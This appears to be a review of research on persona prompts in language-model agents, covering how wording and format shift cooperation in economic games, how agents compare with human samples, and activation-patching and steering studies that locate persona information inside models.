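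The task can reverse the meaning of a trait word. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports on six models playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Qwen3 235B cooperated at a rate of 0.798 under a selfish persona but only 0.072 under a cooperative one, and Grok 4.20 showed a milder reversal. According to the paper, the models most likely took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. If so, they followed the persona but linked it to a different action than the researchers intended.

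The trust-game figures are best treated as rough. Ou and colleagues typed their prompts into the public chatbots between November 2023 and January 2024 and had each model play 30 one-round games against itself in a single reply, so those games are not independent. The persona's effect also changed with the rules. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20% in a single round, 66% at the start of a six-round game and 18% when a die roll could end the game early. Interactions between persona, model and game affected the amount sent about as much as persona alone did.

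### Prose, bullet points and tables

Researchers noticed early that simulations can depend on arbitrary details of a prompt. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, instructed language-model agents to follow established mathematical models of how opinions spread. In the simplest one, each agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbours:

x(i, t+1) = average of x(j, t) over all neighbours j of agent i

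This formula gives the correct next opinion, so Ju and colleagues could measure how far the agents departed from it. The agents approximated it well with some prompts, but their accuracy changed with small differences in wording and even whitespace. Most persona studies have no correct answer to compare with. If two versions of a selfish persona lead to different choices, researchers can't tell which version represents selfishness better.

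A persona's format can matter as much as its content. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, as prose, as a bullet list and as a table. Agents then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0.

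Changing the persona's format completely reversed GPT-5.2's choice against an opponent that always cooperates. Agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the prose persona, which is the whole difference between always defecting (5 points) and always cooperating (3 points).

A follow-up study from October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives fuller figures for games between two identical agents. On GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98.2% with prose and 23.0% with bullet points. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced:

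| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

With 30 runs per condition, the persona had a statistically significant effect on all four models, but most effects of presenting earlier rounds differently were not significant. The game's framing mattered less in Ye and colleagues' experiments than the story did in Wang and colleagues', but the changes were also smaller. Ye and colleagues described the same game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, while Wang and colleagues replaced a disease outbreak with a theft.

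Interaction between agents explains part of the gap on GPT-5.2. Changing prose to bullet points moved cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against fixed opponents but 75.2 points when two agents with the same persona played each other. One probable reason is that an early defection becomes part of the other agent's input and leads it to defect too. Interaction also amplified the effect on Claude and Gemini but slightly reduced it on DeepSeek. In a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues found that format changed the rate of interaction between like-minded agents by 1 to 7 percentage points.

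These results depend on the three texts describing the same persona equally well. A bullet list may give more weight to one item, such as maximising payoff, and so change the emphasis as well as the layout. The program also counted any reply it could not read after one retry as defection, so a format that disrupted the output would make the agent look uncooperative. Even so, the results are a serious problem for studies that test only one version of each persona. If one persona is in prose and another in bullet points, the difference between their agents could come entirely from the layout.

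### Sentence order and graded traits

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, reordered the sentences of a persona without rewording them. Each persona was a short list of statements such as "You are honest in your interactions". The agent then played a dictator game, in which it divided $100 between itself and a coworker. The amount it gave the coworker varied across the orderings, although random sampling may account for some of that variation.

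Their main aim was to adjust the strength of a trait without writing a new prompt for each level. The method runs the same model on two opposite personas, A for high honesty and B for low honesty, and combines the results before choosing each token t. Yeh and colleagues tried two formulas, with a parameter λ setting the strength:

Mixture: p(t) = λ p_A(t) + (1 − λ) p_B(t)

Contrastive: p(t) = softmax(s_A(t) + λ(s_A(t) − s_B(t)))

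Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and s stands for the scores under each persona. Yeh and colleagues write these scores as probabilities, but logits make the example easier. Suppose the choice is between giving $50 and $10, and the logit for $50 is one unit higher than the logit for $10 under persona A and one unit lower under persona B. The contrastive formula gives $50 a probability of 73% at λ = 0, which is persona A alone, and 27% at λ = −1, which is persona B alone. Halfway between them, at λ = −0.5, the probability is 50%. At λ = 1, it rises to 95%, which is higher than either prompt produces.

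Mixing two personas equally does not necessarily produce a moderate one. If persona A always gives $50 and persona B always gives $10, an equal mixture gives each amount half the time, never $30. This may be why Yeh and colleagues found that mixtures tended to jump between extremes on personality questionnaires, while the contrastive formula changed scores more smoothly.

In the dictator game, the correlation between λ and the amount given was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality, the same order that studies of people have found. But λ ranged from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, and only values between −1 and 0 lie between the two personas, so six of the seven settings exaggerated one persona or the other. The correlations show that the traits pushed giving in the expected direction, but not that the method can reproduce the degrees of honesty found in ordinary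 people.

The results also fit the idea of behavioural anchors. The honesty persona says that the agent never takes advantage of others, which is close to an instruction about sharing money, while emotionality has little to do with sharing money. Yeh and colleagues chose concrete descriptions, such as reacting aggressively when someone misbehaves, over general ones such as "quarrelsome". In their experience, models follow concrete descriptions better, but they did not report a direct comparison.

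### What prompt experiments can and can't identify

Minimal pairs and repeated runs can show that a change to the prompt caused a difference in behaviour, but it is harder to show which property of the change was responsible. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), rewording and moving part of a prompt raised cooperation from 0 of 40 runs to 37 of 40. In one condition, adding any of the tested personas reversed the model's choice. Either the personas' meaning or the mere presence of extra text could explain the reversal, because the study had no control using meaningless text of the same length, punctuation and position. Yeh and colleagues came closer to such a control in their questionnaire tests by comparing trait descriptions with irrelevant statements, such as a belief that pineapple belongs on pizza.

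Cooperation over ten rounds reflects both the persona's effect on an agent and the agent's reactions to its opponent. The first move is a cleaner measure of the persona, since the agents have not yet seen each other act. Researchers studying how format affects a simulated society need the ten-round measure, but those looking for a mechanism inside the model should start with the first move.

Even a perfectly controlled prompt experiment can't show whether the word "conversation" prompts talking directly or by leading the model to infer that the character is sociable, since removing the word would reduce talking either way. A null result is just as ambiguous. For example, DeepSeek may respond little to a persona's format because all three versions produce the same internal state, or because they produce different states that lead to the same move.

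## Comparisons with human samples and with real use

A persona can reliably change an agent's behaviour without making it behave like the person described. For example, simulated low-income shoppers might always pay less than simulated high-income ones, even though real shoppers with those incomes pay about the same. Testing for this mismatch requires data from people, such as their answers to the questions the agents were asked or the requests they make of language models.

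### Predicting one person's choices

The most direct test builds a persona from a real person and asks the agent to predict that person's choices. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) did this with 522 Koreans in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, education and interest in the arts. For an art exhibition and a music performance, each person said whether they would attend at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could set their own price, and how much they would then pay. GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered the same questions in Korean, with one person's survey answers in each prompt.

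The models matched 38% to 66% of the answers about the regular price and 57% to 79% of those about setting one's own price. They gave the exact amount 4% to 22% of the time and got every question right for fewer than 5% of people. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, and always guessing the more common answer would do better when most people agree, so even 79% may reflect little knowledge of the individual.

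The exact amount is a harsh test, because an agent that says 9,000 won for someone who said 10,000 is simply wrong. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, raise a more general problem: the same person might answer differently on another day. Suppose someone would pay 10,000 won with a probability of 40%, and 5,000 or 20,000 with a probability of 30% each. A model that knows these probabilities and reports the likeliest amount will match the recorded answer 40% of the time. So will a model that is certain the person always pays 10,000. The total variation distance between the person's probabilities p and the model's probabilities q separates the two:

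TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

It is 0 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. Calculating it requires the person's probability for each possible answer, which can't be worked out from a single answer. Wang, Chen and Wen therefore had 193 people distribute balls among the possible answers to 100 questions. The resulting distributions are still people's own estimates of what they would do.

Choi and colleagues also compared groups by fitting the same regressions to the human and simulated data. Between 55% and 66% of the coefficients for persona variables had the same sign in both. There were probably 29 coefficients, since the reported proportions are all multiples of 1/29. Random signs would match for at least 19 of 29 coefficients (66%) about 7% of the time. With Llama, no variable was statistically significant in both datasets.

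Agreement on signs rose to between 72% and 86% when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with the person's real ones. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce group tendencies reasonably well, but that conclusion depends heavily on this condition, where part of the agreement comes from the person's own data. For example, if someone refused the regular price, that refusal is good evidence that they would make a low offer, whatever their persona.

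Rewriting the survey answers as a life story brought no significant improvement. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' advice to use long life stories, because rewriting the same 65 answers adds no new facts.

### Differences within and between groups

A simulation of a society can be useful even if it gets individuals wrong, as long as it gets groups right. Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* tested whether models get groups right by having ten of them play 10,000 dictator games each. Every agent had a random demographic profile and one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Ma then checked whether each variable raised or lowered giving as it had in studies of people.

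Most models gave either nothing or half. Among people, 36% give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything and about 42% give some other amount.

Human studies agree on the direction of the effect for twelve of Ma's variables. Llama-3.1-405B showed the same direction for ten of them and GPT-4o for two. Eight of the twelve describe the persona, and four describe the situation, such as whether the recipient is a friend. Across all ten models, effects matched the human direction in 40% of cases for persona variables and 65% for situational ones. In nearly all the persona mismatches the model showed no effect, and the effect was reversed in only four.

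Some effects may have gone undetected because there was too little data. Qwen2.5-7B made so many arithmetic errors that only 535 of its games were logically consistent. But GPT-4o had 9,561 consistent games, and its giving did not vary significantly with the persona's age, education, income, gender, marital status or personality type. Ma suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias may weaken the links between these traits and giving. Another possible reason is that descriptions such as "married" and "aged 45" contain no information about sharing money.

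Real members of a group also differ from one another. Flattening means that agents representing a group differ less than its real members do, and a simple measure of it compares variances on the same question:

flattening ratio = variance among the group's agents / variance among the group's people

A ratio below 1 indicates flattening. The agents need to differ in their other traits, as the people do, because copies of one prompt at a low temperature will hardly vary anyway.

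*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026) combined gender, income, politics and personality into 24 personas and ran 50 copies of each on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images. The agents rated 50 photographs of urban scenes on a five-step scale from negative (−2) to positive (+2). On average, 87% of the copies of a persona gave a photograph the same rating. The copies ran at a temperature of 0.1 with a fixed random seed, so this figure measures how repeatable the computation is and is weak evidence of how much a group's members would differ.

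Differences between personas were small. High-income agents gave an average rating of −0.04 and low-income agents −0.32, a gap equal to 7% of the length of the scale. Politics made a difference of 0.10, and gender made none. The 24 personas together accounted for about 0.8% of the variation in ratings. That percentage understates their effect on any one photograph, because much of the total variation came from differences between the scenes, which ranged from pleasant to bleak.

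Agents also gave one of the two extreme ratings in 78% of cases, compared with 35% of the human labels. Without a persona, the same model did so in 65% to 66% of cases. These shares imply a variance of at least 3.1 for the persona agents and at most 2.1 for the human labels. Pooled variance can therefore hide flattening, because the agents' ratings were more spread out than the human labels even though different personas usually rated the same photograph alike. Variance can also miss the pattern in Ma's games, since a group split between giving nothing and giving half may vary a lot even though nobody gives an amount in between.

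Neither study measures flattening directly, because neither compares agents with people from the same group. Da Silva and colleagues used labels from five workers per photograph without matching the workers to personas, so we can't tell whether the low-income agents resembled low-income people. Removing the persona improved agreement with those labels from an F1 score of 0.31 to 0.43 (1 is perfect) on the five-step task, but only 36 photographs had enough human agreement for this comparison. The result is a good reason not to add personas when the aim is an average human judgement.

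Ratings can also miss differences in how agents explain a choice. In a follow-up with a second model, Gemma4, *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) compared the agents' captions with the reasons they gave for their ratings. Captions were only 2% to 4% less similar across personas than within them. Reasons were 15% to 30% less similar, and income again made the largest difference. The prompt partly explains this contrast, since it told agents to write the caption "independently of your persona" and the reason "in YOUR voice". Larger differences are not necessarily more realistic, because a stereotype of poor people would also produce them.

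### Personas and requests from outside the laboratory

Researchers usually invent the personas they test, and those in real use may be less distinct. For their simulated social network, Roytburg and Ippolito copied each agent's name, biography and up to five posts from an archive of Moltbook. The personas were in public use, but the behaviour was simulated, with agents reading a feed and choosing whether to post or comment.

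As more base models shared a network, the base model accounted for more of the variation in comments per post and the persona accounted for less. On held-out data, each accounted for 7% in networks with two models. With three models, the base model accounted for 15% and the persona for 3%, and with four, the base model accounted for 32%. Roytburg and Ippolito attribute the growing gap to the number of models, but the choice of models may explain part of it. All the networks with four models included both gpt-oss, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral, which attracted the fewest, whereas only one of the ten possible pairs includes both.

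The feed doesn't seem to be the main cause of gpt-oss's lead. It favoured posts with many comments, which could have magnified a small early lead, but gpt-oss was already ahead in the first quarter of the runs and its lead then shrank slightly.

The personas did affect what the agents wrote. A classifier given only the text identified the right persona out of 43 in 33% of cases, against 2% by chance, and the right base model out of five in 92%. But once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for writing style and length, persona and model each explained at most another 1% of the variation in comments. The base model's advantage apparently came from its writing style. A persona can be recognisable in an agent's posts but have little influence on how others respond.

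Chatbot users often assign a role for a practical reason, such as getting feedback "like a professor". In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests of this kind from two archives of real conversations (ShareGPT90K and WildChat). They wrote each request with and without the role and added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs. Software checked the constraints, and another language model used checklists to score the rest from 1 to 5.

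| Change when the request included a role | Expert depth (points) | Procedure (points) | Answers meeting all constraints (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | +0.92 to +0.99 | +0.63 to +0.80 | −25 to −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | −20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −17 |

Expert depth measures how well an answer covers things like trade-offs and unusual cases, and procedure measures whether the result is complete and usable. One request asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the request also had the words "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that giving fluids aggressively can be dangerous after a brain injury, and the depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

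The gains varied by model. Llama's gain in depth was not statistically significant, and Claude gained nothing in depth and scored lower on procedure. All eight models followed the constraints less often. Longer answers do not explain the gains or the drop in following constraints, since both remained after an adjustment for length. The scores for depth and procedure also seem fairly reliable, because judges from three other model families found gains too, and three human scorers agreed with the main judge about as well as with one another. Showing that the role's meaning caused the drop would require another control, such as an equally long phrase that assigns no role.

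Agents with roles also tended to add more statistics, institutions or citations with no basis in the conversation. The effect was small. Scores for avoiding such details fell by at most 0.12 points, barely changed for one Qwen model and improved slightly for GPT-5.4. The average decline disappeared after the adjustment for length, so roles seem to cause it mainly by making answers more elaborate. Ji and colleagues did not check the details against outside sources, so some may be true.

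Each conversation then continued for up to five exchanges with a simulated user. Only the first turn is a controlled comparison, because after it the two versions contain different answers and the simulated user responds to each accordingly. Ji and colleagues therefore caution that later turns compare whole conversations and do not isolate the role's effect given a fixed history. If an agent invents a statistic in its first answer and repeats it in the third, the role may have had no influence after the first. A test could isolate that effect by inserting the same earlier turns into both versions and varying only the role.

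The original requests make this evidence more realistic than most, but the constraints and later turns are artificial. The main analysis also included only tasks that Ji and colleagues classed as medium or high in discrimination, so the average effect across all role-play requests may be smaller.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Comparing agents with people can show that an agent ignores something that matters to humans, which prompt experiments alone can't do. Explaining why is harder because, as in the prompt experiments, a missing effect can have more than one cause. When GPT-4o gives the same amount with a male persona as with a female one, it may not be using the information about gender. Two effects could also cancel out, such as a stereotype that women are generous and a learned tendency to treat everyone alike. Ma's regressions can't distinguish these cases.

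The underlying model's share of variation in the social network is just as hard to interpret. Replacing Magistral with gpt-oss changes the architecture, the pretraining text and the post-training together, and rotating the personas doesn't separate them. Giving the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version would help identify the effect of post-training. Separating the explanations for GPT-4o's giving would require its activations, which are private. Ma's later study of internal vectors used an open Llama model instead.

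## Patching experiments that locate persona information

Researchers can both read and overwrite an open model's activations. In activation patching, they overwrite activations to find which ones carry a persona's influence from the prompt to the action.

### Three runs of one model

In a patching experiment, researchers run the same model three times. In the persona run, the model processes the prompt with the persona, and the researchers store its activations. In the neutral run, it processes the same prompt with a neutral phrase in place of the persona. The patched run repeats the neutral run, except that the researchers replace one internal value with the stored value from the persona run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. The replaced value can be the output of an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer, at one or more token positions.

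The normalised effect expresses the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

effect = (patched − neutral) / (persona − neutral)

Suppose an agent keeps the money with a probability of 0.20 under a neutral prompt and 0.70 under a selfish persona. If copying one head's output from the selfish run into the neutral run raises the probability to 0.55, the effect is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.70. That head's output is enough to produce 70% of the persona's effect on this choice. An effect of 0 means the copied output made no difference, and a negative effect means it moved the probability in the opposite direction from the persona. The formula becomes unreliable when the persona hardly changes the behaviour. With probabilities of 0.20 and 0.21, an unrelated increase of 0.01 would count as an effect of 1.

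Two results follow from the architecture alone. If the prompts differ in a single word, patching the residual stream at that word before the first layer has an effect of 1, because it turns one prompt into the other. Patching the final position after the last layer also has an effect of 1, because the model computes its output from that vector. Researchers can use patching to learn where the influence moves from the changed word to the final position.

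*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tracks this movement in a task where the model completes a sentence with the subject of an earlier one. Patches work at the subject word in early layers and at the final token in late layers. In a similar task with names, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds that patches to the small model GPT-2 work at the final position by the last two of its 12 layers. Neither task involves a persona, but a persona word's influence must also reach the final position.

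### From the identity word to the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the influence of one-word identities. They told Llama 3.2 1B that it was a certain kind of student, using 16 single-token words such as "good", "dumb", "Asian" and "White", and gave it about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Their baseline prompt used a "helpful assistant" instead.

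The words had little effect on the answers. Negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.27 percentage points relative to positive ones. The effects of race and colour words followed no clear pattern.

For each of ten pairs of identities, Poonia and Jain ran patching only on questions that the first identity answered correctly and the second incorrectly. The good student got 272 questions right that the bad student got wrong, but the reverse happened on 245. A small change to the prompt could therefore probably have flipped most of these answers. The experiment can still show how the word "good" or "bad" affects the answer, but it is weak evidence about why a bad student would perform worse.

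They copied activations from the first identity's run into the second's and measured how much the correct answer gained on the other options:

Δ = change in the correct answer's logit − change in the average logit of all four options

If the correct logit rises by 0.5 and the average by 0.2, Δ is 0.3. Unlike the normalised effect, Δ doesn't adjust for how far apart the two runs were before patching, so it is hard to compare between pairs. The pair "good" and "sharp" scored noticeably lower than the others, probably because the words have similar meanings and the two runs differed less before patching. The low score therefore does not mean that the patched components matter less for that pair.

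Across all ten pairs, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 of the model's 16 layers had consistently larger effects than other components. Patching the first MLP at the identity word alone had almost the same effect as patching it at every position. In later layers, the effect of patching the MLP at only that word quickly fell to little or nothing.

Poonia and Jain then separated each component's direct effect from its indirect effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the final residual stream while all later components keep their original outputs. The indirect effect is what it causes by changing those later components' outputs. Only MLPs near the end of the network had direct effects, so the early ones must influence the answer through later layers. Poonia and Jain concluded that early MLPs build the meaning of the identity word and that middle attention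 layers use it to shape the answer.

When the researchers patched individual heads, they found eight with a large positive effect and four with a large negative one. Of the eight, five are in layers 9 to 11 and three are in later layers. Several of these heads consistently placed more weight on racial words than on other identities. When the researchers replaced the early MLP output for a racial identity with the output for a word such as "good", those heads placed much less weight on the identity word. This is the best evidence for the proposed chain, because changing the early component altered what the later ones did.

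The result for the early MLPs may not be specific to personas. The model probably needs its first MLP to interpret any word, so replacing "red" with "blue" in a question might produce the same pattern. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in prompts with contradictory examples, where some heads detect the contradiction and later heads resolve it. Patching the earlier heads removes the contradiction, which makes it look as if those heads resolve it. Similarly, changing "bad" to "good" in the first MLP changes the persona before the model has done much with it. The components that turn the persona into a different answer could all come later.

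Poonia and Jain tested patching on 262 questions that the helpful assistant got right and the "Asian student" got wrong, so successfully patching in the assistant's activations was bound to improve the answers. They did not patch the 227 questions that only the Asian student got right. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that identities such as "Asian student" introduce a bias that harms reasoning.

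Layer-level results were broadly similar on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, although Qwen also had strong effects in its first attention layer and its 18th MLP. The researchers tested individual heads only on the smallest model.

### Hints about the user's identity

A conversation can change a model's answers by hinting at who the user is. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied this implicit personalisation in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adapting to a user is different from adopting a character, but both require words early in the context to influence a later choice.

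Each conversation had five user turns containing either hints about one demographic group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, or neutral filler on the same topics. The user then asked for five film recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations from all five models, while hints that the user was White didn't change them for any model.

The two versions of a conversation can differ in length, so their tokens don't always line up. Yan and colleagues therefore patched only the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. They compared whole next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

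effect = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / (JSD(cued, neutral) + 0.005)

Here "cued" is the run with the hints. If the cued and neutral distributions are 0.20 apart, and the patched one is 0.06 from the cued one, the effect is 1 − 0.06/(0.20 + 0.005), or about 0.71. The 0.005 prevents division by nearly zero. The researchers also left out the 40% of conversations in which the hints changed the distribution least.

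Patching the last token can't show where the model first encoded a hint or which heads carried it forward. Ranking layers by their score also favours late layers, because the patched vector in the last layer determines the next token almost by itself and so should score close to 1 in any model. The earliest layer with a high score would be a better guide to when the information reached the last token.

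The measure is also limited to the first token of the answer, which is often the start of a film title. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that token-based measures are often too narrow for generated behaviour such as following instructions. Yan and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing activations with the complete recommendations. For each conversation, they measured the length of the difference between the cued and neutral activation vectors, averaged over the ten highest-scoring layers. For hints that the user was Black, this length correlated with the increase in films associated with Black culture (0.72 to 0.85). For hints that the user was an adult, which had no significant effect on three of the models, the correlations were mostly below 0.2.

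To test whether the models use this difference, the researchers averaged it across conversations to get a direction v of length 1. They then changed each activation h during the run:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α to 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along v. On Qwen3-8B, applying the race direction with α at 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also hinted at age, while a random direction raised it by 0.1 points. The race direction can therefore influence the share of these films. However, an α of 5 reverses the signal and makes it four times as large instead of just removing it, so the result exaggerates how much the share depends on that direction.

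Changing one part of the user's apparent identity often changed another. In the Qwen conversations, the share of age-associated films also fell by about 10 points. The effect was more specific in Mistral, where applying the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and changed the share of race-associated films by only 0.4. The share of targeted films fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model and target, and in three of those seven the share of the other kind stayed the same.

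The direction may also represent a topic instead of an identity. After a mention of Kwanzaa, a model could recommend films about Black culture only because they fit the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the two.

### Three heads for persona and style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce persona behaviour while the model writes. They used the geometry of activations to locate these components, then tested them by steering and switching them off. They studied six traits, including malice, flattery and humour, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

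For each trait, they computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer. This vector is the difference between average activations under prompts that encourage the trait and under neutral prompts. In the residual stream, its direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after the attention output of one layer (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama), and then stayed almost constant.

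They then scored each head in that layer:

score = (head's contribution to the persona vector) · (the whole attention layer's persona vector)

A head scores highly if its contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. In each model, the same three heads scored consistently high for all six traits, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering only these heads, instead of the residual stream or the whole attention output, gave the best balance between a strong trait and coherent text in 20 of 24 comparisons.

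To test whether such heads are necessary, the researchers gave Qwen prompts that encouraged a trait and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait weakened sharply, but zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence ratings and knowledge-test scores remained stable. But this experiment removed heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn, so the three heads in layer 20 may not account for the whole drop. A zero output can also put later layers into a state that no prompt would produce. Replacing each head's output with its value under a neutral prompt would avoid this problem.

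Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, had style modulation heads in several layers, so the pattern of three heads in one layer probably does not hold generally. The traits also describe how the model writes, as scored by another language model, and the heads may matter less when an agent chooses between actions.

### Where personas are easiest to tell apart

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) compared activations for different personas without changing them. They gave three 32-layer models statements that matched or did not match 14 personas based on personality, ethics or politics. One statement for extraversion was "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks". They recorded the activations at the last token of each statement. The models only processed the statements, without being told to adopt the personas.

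They reduced these vectors to their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and measured the distance between the matching and non-matching statements. This distance was largest in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3 8B, the distance for agreeableness rose from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.57 in layer 31.

Much of this increase may reflect longer vectors, since every layer adds to the residual stream. The silhouette score avoids this problem by comparing distances between groups with distances within them. A score near 0 would mean that the groups overlap, and the score rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Later layers therefore separated the statements better, but the groups were already fairly distinct in layer 1.

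Cintas and colleagues then searched the 4,096 numbers in Llama's last layer for those that took unusual values on statements matching a persona. Five ethical positions shared 17.6% of these unusual numbers, and only 0.4% to 1.4% were unique to each position. Four political views shared 9.4%, with 2.1% to 5.5% unique to each, so political views are more separate than ethical ones in this layer. The extra ethical position doesn't explain the difference, because five personality traits shared only 7.6%. The ethical positions may overlap more because their statements all discuss right and wrong in similar words, while the political statements cover different subjects, such as immigration and gay rights.

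### Readable and used information

Information is readable at a point in a model if an outside method can recover it from the activations there. The method is often a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The model uses the information at that point if changing it changes the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses rhyming poetry to explain how information can be readable without being used. A probe may recover the rhyme from the activations at a line break only because attention has gathered it there, even if no later computation uses it.

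*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that probing and patching can each succeed where the other fails in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contain objects changed the count, even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read it well from the same positions, but patching them had no effect, apparently because attention no longer carried the information to the position that produces the answer. Language models may behave differently, but this example shows why the place where a persona is easiest to read may be a poor place to change its effect.

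The persona studies also differ in the text the models processed and the positions the researchers examined:

| Study | Text | Position | Test | Main depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | One-word identity and a question | Identity word and all positions | Patching | MLPs in layers 1–3, attention in layers 9–11, of 16 |
| Yan and colleagues | Hints about the user and a request for films | Last token of the prompt | Patching and removal | Varies with the model and the hint |
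| Izawa and colleagues | Trait prompt and a question | Mainly the response | Steering and setting heads to zero | Layer 14 of 32 or 20 of 28 |
| Cintas and colleagues | A statement of a trait or view | Last token of the statement | Separation only | Final third of 32 layers |

Most of these depths fit a single sequence in which early MLPs interpret the persona word at its own position, middle attention layers carry that information to the positions where the model writes its answer, and differences build up there until the last layer. The attention layers that Poonia and Jain identified are 56% to 69% of the way through their model, and the layers that Izawa and colleagues identified are 44% and 71% of the way through theirs. Cintas and colleagues measured at the end of a complete statement, where the last layers predict the next word, so some of the late separation may reflect differences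 in the predicted word.

This sequence is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, prompts and measures. A direct test would apply probes and patches at every layer and position, using the same persona prompts.

### When several components carry the same information

Patching one component at a time can give misleading results if another component carries the same information. Suppose two heads each carry information about the selfish persona to the final position, and either is enough to raise the probability of keeping the money from 0.20 to 0.70. Copying either head's output into the neutral run reproduces the whole increase, an effect of 1, so the two effects add up to 2. Replacing either output with its neutral value in the persona run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the information. A researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly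 conclude that neither head matters.

The results reverse if the model needs both heads. Copying in only one head's output has no effect, while removing either head's output brings the probability back to 0.20. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by patching in both directions and by patching the heads together as well as separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar distinction for information found with probes. Removing the information tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while patching it in tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour.

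Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that this kind of redundancy is common when models recall facts. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the name for the model to answer correctly. In about 80% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 83% on Qwen3 8B, they found a second set that also worked, usually a longer and deeper one. They caution that the model may not use these alternatives in a normal run.

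In the same experiments, the name's final representation was almost always necessary for a correct answer but often not sufficient. Overwriting it in the first set of layers made the answer wrong in more than 99% of cases, but supplying it without the earlier stages restored the correct answer in only 55.5% of cases on Llama and 44% on Qwen.

Persona prompts could be even more redundant, because many words in a long description express the same trait. Patching one of these words might have little effect while the others still describe the character. Experiments with one-word identities avoid this problem, but their results may not extend to the longer prompts that most agents receive.

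*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that could help in persona experiments. One patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads, to check whether disturbing the model is enough to produce the effect. The other copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, to measure how much of the effect is independent of the particular tokens. For the second control, researchers could copy a head's output from a selfish agent in an unrelated conversation into the agent playing the money game. If that agent then kept more money, the head would probably be carrying information about selfishness in general.

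Izawa and colleagues compared their attention heads with random ones, and Yan and colleagues did the same with their directions. Poonia and Jain reported no such comparison. In their experiment, testing an irrelevant word pair, such as "tall" and "short", would also help show whether the same components respond to any change in the description.

Even with these controls, one head can carry several kinds of information, so copying its output may transfer an agent's tone along with its selfishness. Tracing or patching individual features can separate the two if the features are labeled accurately.

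## Circuit tracing from persona words to outputs

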